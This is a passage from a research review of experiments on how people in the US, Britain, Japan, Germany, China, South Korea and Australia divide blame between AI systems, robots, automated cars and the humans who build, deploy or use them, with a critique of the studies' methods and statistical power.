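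The fifth study described the AI as two components, a large language model that interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. About 160 people from the same two countries took part. When the AI chose the method, they gave the tool a blame rating of 79, the language model 70 and the user 28. When the user ordered the hacking, they gave him 93 and the two components 50 and 48. Participants blamed the component that carried out the hacking more than the one that planned it, but only when the user had not ordered it.

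Dividing up the AI also reduced the user's blame, from 50 to 28 when the AI chose the method. Even compared with the first study's 45, the drop is about 17 points, which would rarely happen by chance. Both added parties were software, which suggests that blame can shift away from the user without another human in the story. Participants may have blamed the user less because the story offered more explanations for the loss. If so, even a neutral technical account from a developer of how its agent works could make the user look less guilty.

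Carro and Lagnado found that people continued to hold humans responsible, and they argue that this runs counter to the responsibility gap. But the gap is about whether it is fair to hold humans responsible, not whether people do. The developer was also negligent in both versions, so a human could fairly be blamed in each and there was no gap to test.

### Explanations, unfairness and harm

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, studied more ordinary decisions than the obvious crime in the bank story. They asked 1,153 US residents about AI used in hiring and emergency medicine. Participants gave separate ratings from 0 to 6 to the AI, its developer and the organisation using it. The paper calls this organisation the user, but this report calls it a deployer because it was a technology firm or a hospital that had put the system into use.

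In the first of three studies, an AI system rejects a job applicant called Taylor. Depending on the version, it gives no reason, says she lacks experience, or says it rejected her because she is a woman. The explanation about experience did not significantly change blame for the AI or the humans, although some scholars have hoped that explanations would help people identify the humans responsible for an AI's decision. The sexist explanation raised blame for the humans but not for the AI.

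| Explanation given | AI | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Lack of experience | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| "Because you are a woman" | 3.2 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

The other two studies moved the story to a hospital, where an AI system wrongly classifies a patient, Taylor, as non-critical. After eight hours, Taylor either gets medication or dies. In one version of the third study, the system used race to assess a kidney patient, which might be legal in a real hospital. Across all three studies, an unfair explanation raised blame most for the developer, and a death raised it most for the deployer. Lima and colleagues suggest that blame depends on what each party controls, because developers decide how a system reaches and explains its decisions, while deployers decide where to use it and therefore how much harm it can do.

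They also conclude that unfairness and harm had little or no effect on blame for the AI. The evidence supports this more clearly for unfairness than for harm. When the patient died, blame for the AI rose by 0.6 points in one hospital study and 0.8 in the other, while blame for the hospital rose by about 0.8 in both. The difference is larger in standard deviations (d of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for the AI and 0.5 for the hospital) because people disagreed much more about the AI.

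The clearest finding about the AI itself is that people disagree over whether a machine can be blamed. Lima and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for their ratings of the AI. In 417 of 993 usable answers, people pointed to the machine's part in the decision or said outright that it was to blame. In 174, they rejected the idea of blaming a machine. The first group blamed the AI about as much as they blamed the humans, and the second gave it almost no blame. The experimental conditions alone accounted for 3 per cent of the variation in blame for the AI, and adding people's reasons raised this to 44 per cent. The link is partly circular, since people were explaining ratings they had just given, but their answers are direct evidence of moral disqualification.

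People who pointed to the machine's role blamed the developer slightly more than others did. Participants also assigned developers and deployers more of the duty to make sure the decision was right. This matches the path model, in which blame for unintended harm depends on obligations.

### What people think a machine knows

Under the path model, people should blame a machine only if they can attribute something like knowledge or intention to it. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested this with 513 US participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In their story, "Jarvis" manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Rain then dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is hurt,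 or a drought leaves many people seriously ill.

Participants thought all three agents had similar knowledge and a similarly weak desire to pollute. They also judged the act equally wrong whoever did it. Knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame. When Jarvis knew of the pollution, average blame was above the midpoint of the scale, even for the robot.

People might say that a robot "knows" something only as a figure of speech, as when a driver says that the car wants to turn left. Stuart and Kneer therefore also offered weaker wordings, such as that the robot "had information" about the pollution. Participants did not prefer these for the robot any more than for the human. However, the story explicitly stated that Jarvis knew, so participants may just have been repeating it.

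A companion experiment partly addresses this problem. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) told 347 US participants that a robot was aware of a 20 per cent risk of pollution, but varied the robot's mental abilities. The simplest robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but none of pollution or human health. A second robot had concepts of pollution and human health and could also reason about people's mental states, and a third had something like emotions as well. Although participants were always told that the robot was aware of the risk, they were much less willing to agree that the simplest one knew it was endangering people, and they blamed it less. Adding emotions made no further difference.

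In the first experiment, the robot received less blame than the human or the company when people fell ill. It also received less blame than a robot whose fertiliser did no harm, but this difference was only barely statistically significant, and only when the robot knew about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer suggest that real harm prompts people to look for a human who can answer for it. The finding needs more support, because the outcome had no significant effect on blame for the robot in the companion experiment, and in the hospital studies by Lima and colleagues, Americans blamed the AI more when the patient died.

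The companion experiment also asked about the farming company that used the robot. Participants thought it was less wrong for the company to rely on either of the more capable robots. They also tended to blame the company less in those cases, though this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart interpret this as blame moving from the company to the robot. But letting a machine with no concept of pollution handle chemicals is itself careless, so participants may have blamed the company less because it had chosen a better robot.

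### Whether seeing a mind in the AI excuses the company

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, examined this kind of shift more directly. Joo recruited participants through Prolific but does not report which country they lived in, so the results cannot represent the public of any country.

In the first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas. They rated the AI's mental capacities, such as planning and feeling emotions, and divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, the AI's share rose by about 4 percentage points and the company's fell by about 3. The programmer's and government's shares did not change significantly. Joo measured perceived mind in this study but did not manipulate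 it, so something else about the participants could explain the pattern.

The second study varied how human the AI seemed. Some of the 163 participants read about an AI with a name, a dog and a favourite film, and others read about a plain program. This time participants rated each party's blame separately, from 1 to 7. The humanlike AI received about 0.7 points more blame than the plain program, but the humans did not receive significantly less and, if anything, their ratings tended to rise.

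The third study again asked participants, 101 in all, to divide 100 per cent of the responsibility. It compared a guitar-playing AI called Tony with an unnamed algorithm, both of which showed violent videos to a small child. Participants gave Tony a larger share than the algorithm, and they gave the company a smaller share when the AI was Tony. However, Joo used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and neither difference would have been significant under the usual two-sided test.

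The company therefore received less blame when the AI seemed to have a mind only if participants had to divide a fixed total. When the shares must add up to 100, any increase in the AI's share reduces someone else's, even if participants blame the humans as much as before. The method can still indicate whose share falls most, which here was the company's rather than the programmer's, but it cannot establish that people excuse anyone. Joo notes that an earlier study found a similar discrepancy between the two methods and urges caution about the results.

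Carro and Lagnado's study differs in design from Joo's, so its developer result may not be the same effect in reverse. Joo made the AI seem more human and kept the list of parties the same, whereas Carro and Lagnado added the developer and did not change the AI. Their developer was negligent, while the company in Joo's third study had complied with government policy. Most importantly, Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the developer without blaming the user less. If the drop in the user's blame is real, it reflects a changed opinion of the user.

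The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Listing more parties may reduce blame for the user, but separate ratings of each party provide little evidence that a more blameworthy AI reduces blame for the people behind it. Joo's second study found no such reduction, and in Lima and colleagues' study, American participants who blamed the machine also blamed its developer slightly more.

### What a comparison between countries must hold constant

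The blame people assign to an AI can change by 27 points out of 100 depending on how much it decided for itself, so participants in every country need to imagine the same degree of autonomy. Describing that autonomy in the story may not be enough. In their third study, Lima and colleagues told some participants that the hospital's system had learned without explicit rules from its developers, but this did not have the intended effect on how autonomous participants thought the system was. A cross-country study should therefore ask participants how much control they think the developer and user had. If Japanese and German readers answer differently, a difference in blame may come from their beliefs about the technology.

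The story must also make clear who set the goal and who chose the harmful method. "The user asked the AI to get the money" could describe an innocent request or an order to steal, and a translator might unintentionally make one reading more likely. British and American participants blamed the AI more than the user under one reading, and the user more than the AI under the other.

Participants in each country also need the same list of parties, described in the same detail. A questionnaire that mentions a negligent developer in one country but not in another could create a false difference between the countries in how much people blame the user. Whether the list includes the AI matters too. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tests what mock jurors do with the AI's share of the fault when they can no longer assign fault to the AI.

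Finally, researchers need to use the same kind of rating in every country, and even then, asking people to divide a fixed total of blame can mislead. Suppose that people in two countries would both give the AI 60 and the user 30 on separate scales, but would give the developer 60 in country A and 90 in country B. If they instead divided 100 per cent in the same proportions, the AI's share would be 40 per cent in A and 33 per cent in B. People in B would seem more lenient towards the AI, although they blame it just as much. Comparisons with Japan carry this risk, because Japanese students in the school food-poisoning study held the organisation more responsible than Americans did, and the cook no less responsible. Separate ratings avoid the problem, but people in different countries may use the scale differently, so a study that collected both kinds of rating would be easier to interpret than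 one that collected only one.

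## The same robot story told in Japan, the United States and Germany

Two groups of researchers have each given people in different countries the same story about a machine's decision and asked them to judge it. One group asked Japanese and American participants about a robot in a mine that can kill one worker to save four. The other asked Japanese, American and German participants about Sparrow's war crime scenario, in which an AI pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. In both studies, some participants read about a human in the machine's place, so the researchers could test whether judgments differed between countries overall and whether the gap between judgments of the machine and the human also differed.

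### One miner or four

Earlier experiments in the United States had found that Americans blamed a robot more than a human for letting several people die when sacrificing one would have saved them. The average effect was small (d = 0.25) across a series of studies with more than 3,000 participants. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) examined whether Japanese participants would show the same pattern.

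The researchers expected culture to affect some judgments more than others. Culture partly shapes whether people think a machine can be morally judged, so they predicted that fewer Japanese than Americans would refuse to judge the robot. They also expected people in the two countries to disagree about what a robot should be allowed to do. People in Japan tend to keep the same relationships for life, which may make them reluctant to sacrifice one person for the good of others. A robot has no such relationships, so Japanese participants should be more willing to let a robot make that sacrifice than to let a human make it. They predicted no difference in blame itself, because people everywhere seem to work it out from causes, intentions and reasons. A difference between the countries would be evidence against this shared-process view.

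In the first experiment, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is inspecting a railway switch in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a wall. Switching the train to a side track would save them but kill a miner working there who is wearing a headset and cannot hear it coming. Participants first said whether switching the train was morally permissible. They then learned what the repairman or robot did and rated the agent's blame on a 100-point slider. They explained both answers in their own words. Each person read about only one agent and one decision.

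In this experiment, Komatsu and colleagues compared 503 Japanese users of a Yahoo! Japan crowdsourcing service with Americans from the earlier studies. For the second experiment, they recruited in both countries at once and got usable answers from 786 Japanese students and 499 American online workers. In this slightly more gruesome version of the story, the agent could stop the train by opening a chute and dropping a load of coal on the track, but a worker would fall through with the coal and die.

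The table shows average blame, leaving out people who refused to treat the robot as something that can be judged.

| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Switch story, Japan: sacrifices one | 38.3 | 36.3 |
| Switch story, Japan: lets four die | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Chute story, both countries: sacrifices one | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Chute story, both countries: lets four die | 14.3 | 23.7 |

The robot and the human received about the same blame for sacrificing the one worker, but the robot received eight or nine points more than the human for doing nothing. This pattern narrowly missed statistical significance in the switch story (p = 0.06) but was significant in the chute story (p = 0.02), where it did not differ significantly between Japan and the United States.

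Komatsu and colleagues suggest that the pattern may come more from how people judge humans than from how they judge robots. People can imagine freezing at the chute themselves, so they blame a human less for freezing. They find it harder to see why a robot would hold back. In terms of the path model, only the human has a reason that lowers blame.

Participants blamed the robot more than the human for letting the four die, but the difference was, oddly, smaller in the United States (d = 0.24) than in Japan (d = 0.42), and the American difference was not significant on its own. One reason is that only 192 of the 499 Americans had read about a human. Komatsu and colleagues also checked earlier American data on the chute story and found effects of 0.43 and 0.42, close to the Japanese figure.

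Komatsu and colleagues then looked only at people who had said that opening the chute was permissible and who read that the agent left it shut. In both countries, these people gave the robot just under 17 points more blame than the human. This check bears directly on the shared-process view because it compares people who agree about what the agent may do. However, it covers only about 250 people, and the researchers ran it after the main American result fell short.

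Japanese and American participants did differ over whether the agent was allowed to act. In the chute story, 51 per cent of Japanese participants would permit a robot to act and 40 per cent would permit a human. Among Americans, 55 per cent would permit a robot and 57 per cent a human. This interaction between country and type of agent (p = 0.04) is in the predicted direction, but it concerns permission, not blame.

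The difference between the countries also did not appear in the switch story, where Japanese participants again favoured the robot by 10 points and the earlier American sample did so by 8. The gap was therefore stable in Japan but varied between stories in the American comparison group, which had only 127 people. Komatsu and colleagues conjecture that harder dilemmas bring out cultural norms more clearly. The choice of dilemma also mattered in *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas* (2023), where participants held humans and robots to similar norms in the standard trolley case. In the footbridge case, where saving several people means pushing one to his death, more participants thought a robot should act than thought a human should.

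### Refusing to blame a robot

To find out whether participants thought a robot could be blamed, Komatsu and colleagues searched the participants' written explanations for signs of moral disqualification, such as the remark that it was only a robot or that its designers were at fault. They did not ask the question directly. A keyword program searched the explanations first, and the researchers checked its results by hand.

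In the chute experiment, 18.7 per cent of the Japanese who read about the robot disqualified it, compared with 25.1 per cent of the Americans (p = 0.04). The whole difference came from their explanations of blame. When people explained what the robot was permitted to do, 4.6 per cent disqualified it in each country. Most people seem willing to apply a rule to a robot, but some are reluctant to blame it for its choice.

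The rate in the switch experiment was 16.3 per cent, compared with 32 per cent in three earlier American studies. The difference is therefore consistent in direction but varies in size. For the chute experiment, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 percentage points. The measurement may also have worked less well in Japanese. The program and the human coders agreed on 97 per cent of the American explanations and 92 per cent of the Japanese ones. That five-point difference matters more than it seems to, because most explanations contain no disqualification and are easy to agree on.

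Japanese participants' beliefs about robots did not explain why fewer of them refused to blame the machine. On 10-point scales, they credited robots with more capacity for feelings such as fear and joy (3.5 against 2.2) and said they would trust the robot more (6.5 against 6.0). They also rated robots higher on thinking and self-control, though answers to these questions were not very consistent with one another. However, they tended to picture a more machine-like robot than the Americans did. The popular account of Japan is roughly right about these beliefs, but none of them predicted the difference in disqualification. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies and lists cultural context among the things that can lead people to see a machine as a moral agent. It is still unclear which part of the culture has this effect.

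### Why lower blame in Japan is not leniency towards robots

Japanese participants in the chute experiment gave an average of 26.6 points of blame, and Americans gave 36.5. The difference is statistically solid, but it doesn't show that the Japanese are especially lenient toward robots, because the averages combine ratings of robots and humans. It is a country main effect, like the one in the first of the two imaginary studies described earlier. Participants blamed the robot more than the human for letting the miners die, and this gap was, if anything, larger in Japan than in the United States.

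Different norms do not easily explain the lower ratings either. Japanese participants blamed agents who opened the chute less than Americans did, even though they were less likely to think opening it was permissible. The difference in blame between the countries was also larger for agents who opened the chute than for agents who left it shut. Japanese participants may be more reluctant to blame anyone in a tragic dilemma, or more reluctant to give high ratings, but we can't tell which from these data.

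The comparison leaves out people who disqualified the robot, which complicates it because more Americans than Japanese did so. If all of them had given the robot no blame, as such people came close to doing in the hiring and hospital studies by Lima and colleagues, including them would lower the American average for robots by a quarter and the Japanese average by a bit less than a fifth. If each country's average for robots started near its overall average, the American figure would drop from about 36 to 27 and the Japanese one from about 27 to 22. Americans would still blame robots more than the Japanese did, but by 6 points instead of 10, while the gap for humans would stay at 10. Under these assumptions, Americans would be more lenient than the Japanese toward robots relative to humans.

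Counting the disqualifiers as zeros also changes the main result. With both countries combined, a robot that opened the chute would get about 33 points, well below the human's 41. A robot that left it shut would get about 19, still above the human's 14 but by only half as much as before. So whether people blame robots more or less than humans depends partly on how researchers treat the roughly one in five participants who reject the question. Komatsu and colleagues had a good reason to remove them, since they wanted to know how people blame a robot once they accept that it can be blamed. But an estimate of how a whole public would react needs to include them.

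### A pilot bombs surrendering soldiers

Kneer and Christen kept the ratings of all participants, including those who thought a machine couldn't be responsible. In their story, a general called Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot is either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated how wrong the bombing was. Then, on scales from 1 to 7, they rated how causally and morally responsible the pilot was, and then the general. The question about causal responsibility always came first, partly to encourage people to distinguish it from moral responsibility.

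The researchers recruited 398 online workers and dropped those who failed an attention check, answered implausibly fast or were not native speakers. That left 307 people, of whom 103 were in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

People judged the bombing about equally wrong whether an AI or a human pilot carried it out, but they held the AI less responsible than the pilot. They also held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The table gives the size of each difference as d.

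| Effect of replacing the human pilot with an AI | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot held less responsible | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General held more responsible | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Change in the average of pilot and general | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The effects in the first two rows are statistically significant in all three countries, but the effects in the last row are not significant in any of them. The figures in the last row come from Kneer and Christen's 2023 draft, which otherwise reports the same sample and test results as the version published in 2024.

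The AI's average rating for moral responsibility was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close enough to the midpoint in Japan that the difference could be chance. Most of these participants evidently did not balk at the idea of a morally responsible machine, although Sparrow had supposed that people would. Some may have, but Kneer and Christen did not ask for explanations, so nobody knows how many people gave the AI the lowest rating because they thought the question made no sense. If this was more common among the Germans, that alone could explain why their ratings of the AI and the human pilot were so far apart.

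In Japan, participants held the general clearly responsible whichever pilot he sent. In the United States and Germany, they did so only when he sent the AI, and with a human pilot his average rating was not reliably above the midpoint. This pattern fits the older research on rank and organisations, and would be expected if people in Japan think that leaders answer for what their subordinates do, as the Japanese students in the food-poisoning study seemed to. But a rating that is reliably above the midpoint in one country and not in another does not establish that the countries differ. Kneer and Christen report a small overall difference between countries in how responsible participants held the general, but they did not directly compare Japan with either of the others. Swapping the pilot had a similar effect on the general's responsibility in all three countries (p = 0.616 for the interaction).

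The pilot's rating fell about as much as the general's rose, so their average hardly changed. Kneer and Christen take this as support for Danaher's retribution gap. The ratings were above the midpoint of the scale in every country, but they should have been near the bottom if ordinary people agreed with the philosophers who say that nobody is responsible in such a case.

That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the public will not care when an AI commits a war crime. It is weaker evidence about retribution, because participants rated responsibility, not punishment. The average also includes the AI's share, and nobody can punish the AI. A human pilot and a general could both stand trial, but when the pilot is an AI, only the general could, and participants held the general less responsible than they held a human pilot. They assigned much of the responsibility to a party that cannot suffer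 for it, which is the situation that worried Danaher.

The average may also have changed. In all three countries, the pilot's responsibility fell by more than the general's rose, at least in units of d, so any real change was probably a decrease. In Germany, the data are compatible with anything from no change to a fall of about 0.7. The draft reports in a footnote that the study had a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.5. That is right for all 307 participants together, but the chance for a single country was between about 65 and 80 per cent.

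### How large a difference the studies could have missed

Kneer and Christen conclude that their results show "astonishing homogeneity across the three cultures", although the effect on the pilot's responsibility was nearly twice as large in Germany as in the United States. Interpreting that gap requires knowing how large a difference between countries the study could have detected.

The German and American effects differ by 1.22 − 0.62 = 0.60. When n people are split evenly between two stories, the standard error of d is roughly

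SE = √(4/n + d²/2n)

The standard error is about 0.20 for both the 117 Germans and the 103 Americans, so the standard error of the gap between them is √(0.20² + 0.20²), or about 0.28. The gap is a little over twice that, which would normally count as just significant.

However, the difference between Germany and the United States could well be due to chance. It is the widest of the three gaps between pairs of countries, and singling it out after seeing the results makes it look like stronger evidence than it is. If the three countries did not differ at all, the widest gap would still be this large in about 9 per cent of studies. This agrees well with the published test of the interaction, which takes all three countries together and gives p = 0.088.

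The gap could also be real and large. Taken by itself, it has a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) from about 0.04 to 1.16. Germans and Americans might therefore judge AI pilots almost alike, or they might differ by more than a standard deviation, which a psychologist would call a very large cultural difference. A non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if the countries were the same, and in a small study that is often true even when the countries differ.

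We can also ask how often a study of this size would notice a moderate difference. Suppose that the true gap between two countries were 0.3, half of what Kneer and Christen observed between Germany and the United States. Their study would detect it less than one time in five. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, which is the usual target, the gap has to be 2.8 times its standard error. (The figure is 1.96 for reaching significance plus 0.84 for doing so in 80 per cent of studies.) With n people in each country, the standard error of the gap is about √(8/n), so

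n = 8 × (2.8 / 0.3)² ≈ 700

That means 700 people per country, or 2,100 in total, about seven times as many as took part. Allowing for the three comparisons between pairs of countries would raise the number further.

Showing that two countries are the same is even harder. Researchers would have to state in advance the largest difference they consider negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. Even with 700 people per country, the interval would extend about 0.2 on either side of the estimate.

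The mine study was larger, so its estimate was somewhat more precise. The extra blame for a robot that let the miners die was 0.42 in Japan and 0.24 in the United States, a gap of 0.18 with a standard error of about 0.17. The confidence interval runs from roughly −0.16 to 0.52, and the study had about a 40 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.3. This rules out a very large difference between the countries, but not one that would matter to a company or a court.

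Komatsu and colleagues anticipate this objection and give two reasons to think the similarity is more than an absence of findings. First, they argue that the study was sensitive enough to detect cultural differences, because the same participants differed by country in their norms, their trust in the robot and their willingness to judge it. But most of these differences were simple gaps between two groups, which take far fewer people to detect than an interaction does. Only the difference over what the agent was allowed to do concerned how people judge a robot compared with a human, and it only just reached significance. Second, they argue that noise would be unlikely to produce the same peculiar pattern in both countries, with the robot receiving extra blame for inaction but not for action. This argument is more convincing as evidence of a common pattern, but it doesn't show that the effect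 is equally strong in both countries.

The ratings in the two studies do not support the claim that Japanese people see robots as nearly human and so judge the two more alike than Americans do. The gap between ratings of the human and the machine was 0.18 larger in Japan than in the United States in both the mine and the war crime, though the machine was judged more harshly than the human in one and less harshly in the other. Neither difference between the countries is distinguishable from zero, so the ratings do not refute the claim either. The best evidence for it here is still the lower rate of disqualification.

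### Words, scales and samples

Translation can introduce errors that adding participants would not reduce. For their switch story, Komatsu and colleagues had a professional translate the English into Japanese and a second professional, who had not seen the original, translate it back. They then compared the two English texts and revised the Japanese where they differed. This method, called back-translation, catches mistakes about who did what, but it is less good at catching words that match in a dictionary but differ in use. One translator will turn "responsibility" into the Japanese *sekinin* and another will turn it back into "responsibility", so the two English texts will match. But *sekinin* also covers duty and legal liability, and a Japanese leader who resigns over a subordinate's failure is said to "take" it. A Japanese participant who gives General Smith a high rating may mean that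 he should answer for the bombing, not that he was at fault.

A translation can change how people rate both humans and robots, or robots alone. If the Japanese word for blame is harsher than the English one, people will be less willing to apply it to either, which would produce a country main effect such as the 10-point difference in the mine study. A word that suits people but sounds absurd for a machine would lower only the robots' ratings. The result would be an interaction between country and agent that looks exactly like the effect of a cultural belief about robots. Kneer and Christen suggest repeating their study with differently worded questions, which would help show whether a result depends on one word. Asking people to explain their ratings would also help.

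People also differ in how they use rating scales, which is called response style. Suppose people in two countries share an opinion that would lead them to rate a human pilot at 6.4 and an AI pilot at 4.4, but people in one country avoid the ends of the scale and pull every rating a quarter of the way towards the midpoint of 4. Their ratings become 5.8 and 4.3, and the gap between human and AI shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.5. Comparing raw points would wrongly suggest that they distinguish less between humans and machines. Effect sizes mostly avoid this problem because the same habit also shrinks the spread of the ratings by a quarter, which leaves d unchanged.

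Blame ratings are hard to compare when they pile up at one end of the scale. The human who left the chute shut received an average of only 14 points out of 100, so many participants must have given very little blame or none. Where people tend to give low ratings, they have hardly any room to rate the human below the robot, and the gap between the two may look smaller than it is. As a simple precaution, researchers could have every participant also rate a few ordinary human wrongdoers, to see how people in each country use the scale before comparing their ratings of machines.

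Differences between the samples also make the countries hard to compare, mainly in the mine study. The Japanese participants in the chute experiment were students who took part as coursework. They were 21 years old on average, and about 70 per cent were men. The Americans worked for pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, had an average age of 37 and included slightly more women than men. Any simple difference between the two groups, including the difference in disqualification, could therefore be due to age, sex or education. The switch experiment provides some evidence against this explanation for disqualification, because its Japanese participants were 46 on average and disqualified the robot about as often as the students did. However, overall blame differed between the two Japanese samples. Averaged over its four versions, the switch story drew about 32 points of blame from the older participants,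 5 points more than the chute story drew from the students. This difference, found within Japan when both the story and the sample changed, was half as large as the difference between Japan and the United States.

Differences between the countries' samples distort the comparison between robot and human less, because the researchers randomly assigned people to stories within each country. They can still distort estimates of how that comparison varies by country if, say, young people everywhere judge robots differently from older people. Kneer and Christen matched their groups better. All three groups were online workers, with average ages between 36 and 40, and between 39 and 49 per cent of each group were women. Their results represent people who do small paid tasks online, who probably know more about software than the general population does.

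All these participants judged a disaster that had happened to somebody else, so their answers cannot show how users who lose money or get hurt would judge. Those users may judge differently, and culture could matter there too. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment in which Japanese participants stood to lose a few hundred yen through a failure involving a human, a robot or a computer. The paper notes that the results may not carry over to other countries, because Japanese people reportedly tend to attribute failures to themselves. People elsewhere might be more inclined to hold the robot responsible.

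### Outside the rich democracies

Japan, Germany and the United States differ in language, religion and history, but Kneer and Christen point out that all three are educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. All three also have mature legal systems and a good deal of automation. Similar judgments in these countries may reflect a shared human psychology or what people learn from living in that kind of society. Kneer and Christen call for studies in many more cultures and languages.

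A brief search found no multi-country replication of either study, and no comparable study of blame for robots in Africa, South Asia, Latin America or the Middle East. The nearest thing to an independent check within Japan is an earlier study by Komatsu, which gave Japanese participants a translation of the mine story and did not find the American pattern. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, neither the type of agent nor its decision affected how wrong Japanese participants thought the decision was. Komatsu and colleagues argue that this study differed from the American one in too many ways for a fair comparison. More recent work has mostly examined other questions. For example, *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) compares whether people in Germany and Japan accept robots, not whom they blame.

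Research on dilemmas faced by humans covers more countries, though it too has large gaps. *Beyond Trolleyology* notes that few of even these studies directly compare cultures. One exception is *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022), which had participants in 45 countries on every inhabited continent. In all 45, people were more willing to sacrifice one person by throwing a switch than by pushing someone off a footbridge. Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021) found that Iranians and Americans mostly judge everyday dilemmas similarly (*Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*). Both results make it more plausible that judgments of robots would also follow a common pattern outside the rich democracies.

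But other comparisons found differences. *Beyond Trolleyology* also describes a study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person to save several. And in some of the small-scale societies that Barrett and colleagues studied, people gave intention much less weight than in others. Where people give it little weight, the gap between a human pilot and an AI pilot might be much smaller than in any of the three countries that Kneer and Christen studied. Researchers could test this with the existing stories, and the 45-country study shows that they can recruit the participants.

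## Crashes of automated cars in China, South Korea and Western countries

Researchers have asked people in China, South Korea, Australia, the United States and Britain whom they blame when an automated car hits someone. The results appear to conflict. In some experiments, participants blamed the driver more than the car, while in others they blamed an automated car more than a human driver for the same mistake. The studies took place in different countries, but their crash scenarios also differed in who was driving, who made the mistake and whom participants could blame, so culture may not explain the different results.

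### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides cars into six levels by how much of the driving the car does. A human does all of it at Level 0 and gets some help from the car at Level 1. At Level 2 the car can handle the driving for long stretches, but the human must supervise it constantly. At Level 3 the human can stop supervising but must take over when the car alerts them. A Level 4 car needs no human help in the conditions it can handle, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. In the experiments, a Level 5 car usually has no steering wheel or pedals, so the person inside is only a passenger. Researchers often call the middle levels "semi-autonomous" or "partially automated".

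In all these cases, the user is the person in the car, whether driving, supervising or riding. The manufacturer is the developer, and a company that runs driverless taxis is the deployer.

### How blame moves as the car takes over

In *Human and machine drivers*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023) surveyed 1,657 people in China and South Korea about imaginary crashes modelled on the 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its backup driver was distracted. Depending on the version, the human supervised the car, served as its backup driver or was a passenger. The more automated the car was, the less responsible participants held the human, partly because they thought the human had less control.

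This was true in both countries, whether the pedestrian was injured or killed, and whether participants rated the parties separately or divided a fixed amount of responsibility among them. When a Level 3 car and its driver jointly caused the crash, participants wanted the driver and the manufacturer to share the responsibility.

In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, Pöllänen, Read and colleagues (2020) told 396 Australians that a car had hit a pedestrian at an intersection, without saying that anyone had made a mistake. Participants rated how much each of five parties was to blame, from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot), and the table shows the averages.

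| | Manual car | Semi-autonomous car | Fully autonomous car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or user | 5.3 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Pedestrian | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Car | 1.7 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Manufacturer | 1.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Government | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

Participants blamed the driver of a semi-autonomous car as much as the driver of an ordinary car, although the semi-autonomous car was doing the driving. They blamed the driver less only when the car was fully automated. The manufacturer's blame was 2.5 points higher for the semi-autonomous car than for the ordinary one, so participants were adding blame rather than moving it from one party to another. Asking them to divide a fixed total of blame would have hidden this, because the driver's share would have dropped from 36 to 28 per cent.

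Pöllänen and colleagues recruited participants through social media, email lists and a pool of students, and 71 per cent were women, so the exact averages may not hold for Australians in general. The differences between columns are more trustworthy, because the survey software assigned each person to a type of car at random.

### Passengers with no control

Australian participants gave users of fully autonomous cars an average blame rating of 2.5, on a scale where 1 meant no blame. This might only reflect careless answers, since mistakes by people who meant to answer 1 could only raise the average. In another study, about a third of participants blamed the "driver" of a fully automated car, but that word may have suggested that the person was driving.

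In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) compared users of driverless cars with passengers in ordinary taxis, who have just as little control and whom the law does not normally hold responsible for a crash. They ran six experiments in China and one in South Korea, with 2,668 people in total. In the basic story, a driverless car is carrying its owner along a city street when a pedestrian suddenly crosses. The driving system malfunctions, and the car hits and injures the pedestrian while the owner is looking at a phone. Other participants read about a passenger in a driverless taxi or in a taxi with a human driver.

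In most of the experiments, participants divided 10 points between the person in the car and one other party: the manufacturer for the private car, the manufacturer and operator for the driverless taxi, and the driver for the ordinary taxi. They did this three times, for who caused the injury, who deserved condemnation and who was legally responsible. Zhai and colleagues averaged the three answers because they were so similar, so their results do not separate blame from the other two judgments.

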